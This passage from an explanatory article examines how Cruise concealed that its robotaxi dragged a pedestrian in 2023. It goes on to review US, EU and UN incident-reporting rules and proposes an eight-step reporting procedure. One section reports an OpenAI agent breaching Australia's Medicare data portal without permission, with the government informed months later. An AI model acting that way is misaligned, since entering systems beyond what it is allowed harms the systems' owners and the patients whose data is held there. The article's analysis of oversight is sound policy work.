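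The car automatically sent the remote centre a three-second clip and then a 14-second clip. Both showed the collision but not the dragging, so anyone at Cruise who relied on them would have missed the most important fact. The company had a written procedure for such events, but staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive" and concentrated on news coverage.

### What Cruise told officials

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. In its summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise says its representatives planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They expected officials to ask about the dragging, so they did not mention it.

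| Audience | What Cruise provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Journalists** | A video that ended at the impact | They did not learn of the dragging |
| **City police, fire and transport officials** | The full video | They noticed the dragging and asked about it |
| **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)** | The full video, over a poor connection | The DMV said it learned of the dragging later, from another agency |
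| **NHTSA, in the morning** | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video whose key part failed to play | Officials did not hear about the dragging |
| **NHTSA, later that day** | A written report that omitted the dragging, and a copy of the full video | Officials could discover the dragging only by watching the video |

The city officials who noticed the dragging had no power to regulate robotaxis, and the agencies that could regulate them did not notice it. According to Koopman, Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet".

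NHTSA had the evidence from that afternoon on, but an official who read the written account had no reason to look for a second movement. Cruise's updated report on October 11 still omitted the dragging. The DMV demanded the full video, began reviewing it with Cruise on October 13 and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until November 2, a month after the crash. It also recalled 950 cars.

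### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

In 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports. Cruise also corrected its reports on four other crashes. That November, the company reached an agreement with federal prosecutors and paid a separate $500,000 criminal fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation.

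Ten months earlier, the law firm Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. That finding and the admission can both be true, because the finding mainly concerns the October 3 meetings, where Cruise played or tried to play the full video, while the admission concerns the written report.

The lawyers' finding and Cruise's admission also carry different weight. "Not established" means the lawyers had not found enough proof of intent, but they had not ruled it out. They interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but nobody from the DMV. In the admission, Cruise itself accepted a criminal charge that has intent as an element. The admission does not identify which employees had that intent, and it is not a conviction. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement during its three-year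 term.

The admission is the stronger evidence about the written report. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission to a paralegal who worked with "little oversight", but Koopman points to messages in the same investigation showing that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director both approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging. An innocent explanation remains possible for the meetings. Even so, Cruise's representatives knew that the connection was poor and that the dragging was their biggest issue, and any of them could have prevented the misunderstanding with one sentence.

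### How often remote staff intervene

Regulators and the public also lack information about ordinary operation. All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's 2026 inquiry declined to say how often remote staff help their vehicles. His office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. It is most concerned about Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely.

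The companies treat the rate at which their cars request human help as confidential business information. Their commercial argument is reasonable, because a competitor could use the rate to estimate a company's staffing costs and how far its software had progressed. The rate can also mislead on its own. Suppose one company's cars send ten requests per 1,000 miles but resolve nine before anybody answers, while another's send three and act on all three answers. The first company's rate is more than three times as high, even though its cars depend on people only a third as much.

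Publishing only the number of requests for help could make cars less safe, because a company could improve its ranking by programming its cars to make fewer requests. The Cruise car needed to wait for help, but such a ranking would have rewarded the company for letting it carry on.

These are good reasons not to publish a ranking of companies, but weak reasons to withhold the figure from a regulator. Each company could report, for the same number of miles, how many requests its vehicles sent, how many replies changed what a vehicle did, and how many of those replies were wrong. The regulator could keep the details confidential and publish industry totals. Without such figures, nobody outside Waymo can tell how common wrong answers like the agent's in Austin are.

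### Rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | What it makes visible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US crash-reporting order** | In force until April 2028 | Individual crashes, within five days if serious | Dangerous events without a crash, miles driven, remote interventions |
| **EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems** | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | A system's limits, arrangements for human oversight, serious incidents | Most cars and aircraft, and near misses |
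| **UN Regulation 171**, on driver assistance | In force in countries that apply it | Safety-critical events while the system is on or just after | Driverless vehicles |
| **UN Regulation 185**, on automated driving | Not yet in force | The safety case, safety management and events in service | Remote assistance and driver assistance |

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies when a crash leads to a tow. The five days start when a company hears an allegation of a crash, even an unverified one. A crash also counts if the automated vehicle may have contributed to it without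 touching anything, for example by braking suddenly in front of another car.

The order requires companies to report only crashes. That excludes the school-bus violations, the cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout, and most of the interference with emergency workers that prompted NHTSA's letter of July 2026. NHTSA can investigate such events, but it has to learn about them some other way.

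The order replaced a version that gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency's follow-up often began several days later, and that most companies contact it directly about notable crashes anyway. The Cruise case gives some support to the change because the deadline was not the problem there. The company knew about the dragging before it filed its one-day report, and its ten-day update was no better. But the case also shows that early contact with the agency does not guarantee an honest account.

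Companies also no longer have to confirm that they had nothing to report in a given month, and this change may matter more. It saves paperwork, but NHTSA cannot tell whether a company that files no reports had no crashes or failed to report them.

The public sees less of a company's crash report than NHTSA does, because the company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential. These include parts of the written narrative, the section in which Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

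Carmakers and consumer advocates both criticise the order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, objects that the data don't account for miles driven and wants to end reporting for Level 2 systems. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that NHTSA has already stopped requiring reports of some Level 2 crashes that end in a tow. The industry group is right about mileage, but the remedy is to collect mileage data. NHTSA required Cruise to report its mileage, fleet size, traffic citations and major software updates in the 2024 settlement. It could ask every robotaxi company for the same information.

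The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy, known limits and foreseeable dangers. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand those limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Suppliers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten if somebody has died. They may send an incomplete report first. They must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

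EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now take effect on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, including triage of emergency patients, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it takes effect on the same dates.

The duty to describe known limits would be useful for a system like Autoland, whose manual supplement did not mention that it cannot go around. But aircraft and cars remain under their own approval laws, and most of the act does not apply to them directly. Medical devices come under the act, but manufacturers will still report injuries mainly under existing device rules.

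In June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a technical regulation that countries have to write into their own law. The other, Regulation 185, lets countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, so no earlier than late January 2027.

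Under the UN text, a developer will have to present a safety case, show how it manages safety, and keep reporting once vehicles are in use. The text also replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in places with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, since the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition.

GlobalAutoRegs records that the working group has left remote assistance for later, although the crash in San Francisco and the wrong answer in Austin both involved remote staff. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that the new rules also exclude driver assistance. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance separately and requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of safety-critical events "as soon as practical". That wording allows for difficult cases but sets no fixed deadline for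 reports.

### The Medicare portal breach

Reporting rules triggered by a crash also miss harm done by software agents outside vehicles. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

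OpenAI may not have discovered the breach immediately, so a fair judgement of the company depends on when it did. The delay mattered to the government whatever the reason, because only the people who run the portal could check its logs, close the weakness and decide whether to warn patients. The effects turned out to be minor, but for about three months the government could not establish that for itself.

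Emergency workers in San Francisco knew there had been a crash, and city officials could ask about the video, but in the Medicare case the government did not know there was anything to ask about. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that duty does not require them to tell affected governments outside the EU. A rule for agents should require the developer to notify both its own regulator and the owner of the affected system.

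### A reporting procedure

On the night of the Cruise crash, the most urgent decision was whether the company's other cars should keep running, since any of them might move with a person underneath. The fact that could have changed that decision was available within seconds. A procedure that would have carried it to the people who needed it has eight steps:

1. **Record what witnesses saw.** Remote staff call emergency services if anyone may be hurt, then write down what they saw and heard before they take another request. This applies to contractors as well as employees.
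2. **Put a witness in direct contact with the incident leader.** The leader repeats the account back, and nobody may label the event minor until someone has watched the whole recording.
3. **Save the full sequence.** The recording runs from at least 30 seconds before the first impact until rescuers take charge of the vehicle. Any shorter clip carries a note of what it omits.
4. **Stop the dangerous behaviour.** Until engineers know the cause, no car in the fleet moves after a collision without a person's approval. If the company cannot arrange this, it stops the fleet.
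5. **Write one fact sheet for everyone.** It lists each contact, each movement of the vehicle, the injuries and what is still unknown. Regulators, city officials and journalists all get the same facts, apart from private details about the victim.
6. **State the worst facts aloud.** A video supports the statement but doesn't replace it. The speaker asks officials to confirm what they have understood, and sends the same facts in writing that day.
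7. **Have a safety officer sign the report.** The officer must have watched the full recording, and a witness checks the text. Lawyers and communications staff may suggest wording but may not remove a fact.
8. **Correct every copy.** If the company learns that a report or briefing was incomplete, it tells everyone who received it within 24 hours.

The most important line in Cruise's fact sheet could have been "After hitting the pedestrian, the car stopped, then moved about 20 feet with her underneath." The remote staff or the contractors at the scene could have supplied most of that information before 11 p.m. If the written report had included that sentence, the video's failure would not have kept regulators from learning that the car dragged her.

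Even without a crash, the procedure should start when a system breaks a safety law, obstructs emergency workers or enters a computer system without permission. The fact sheet for the Medicare breach would have listed what the agent accessed, when it did so, and what OpenAI did not yet know. The portal's owners needed that information as soon as OpenAI had it, even if the company was still investigating the cause.

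A company that wants to hide something can ignore all eight steps, so regulators need their own checks. NHTSA discovered Cruise's omission by watching the video, which suggests that the agency should compare every serious crash report with the recording. Remote staff and contractors should also be able to contact the regulator directly without risking their jobs.

Fines alone are a weak deterrent. Under the current order, the maximum is $27,874 a day for each violation, so a company that left a false report uncorrected for 30 days could be fined about $836,000. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in California. Regulators should therefore require companies, as a condition of every permit, to report fully and correct their mistakes promptly.
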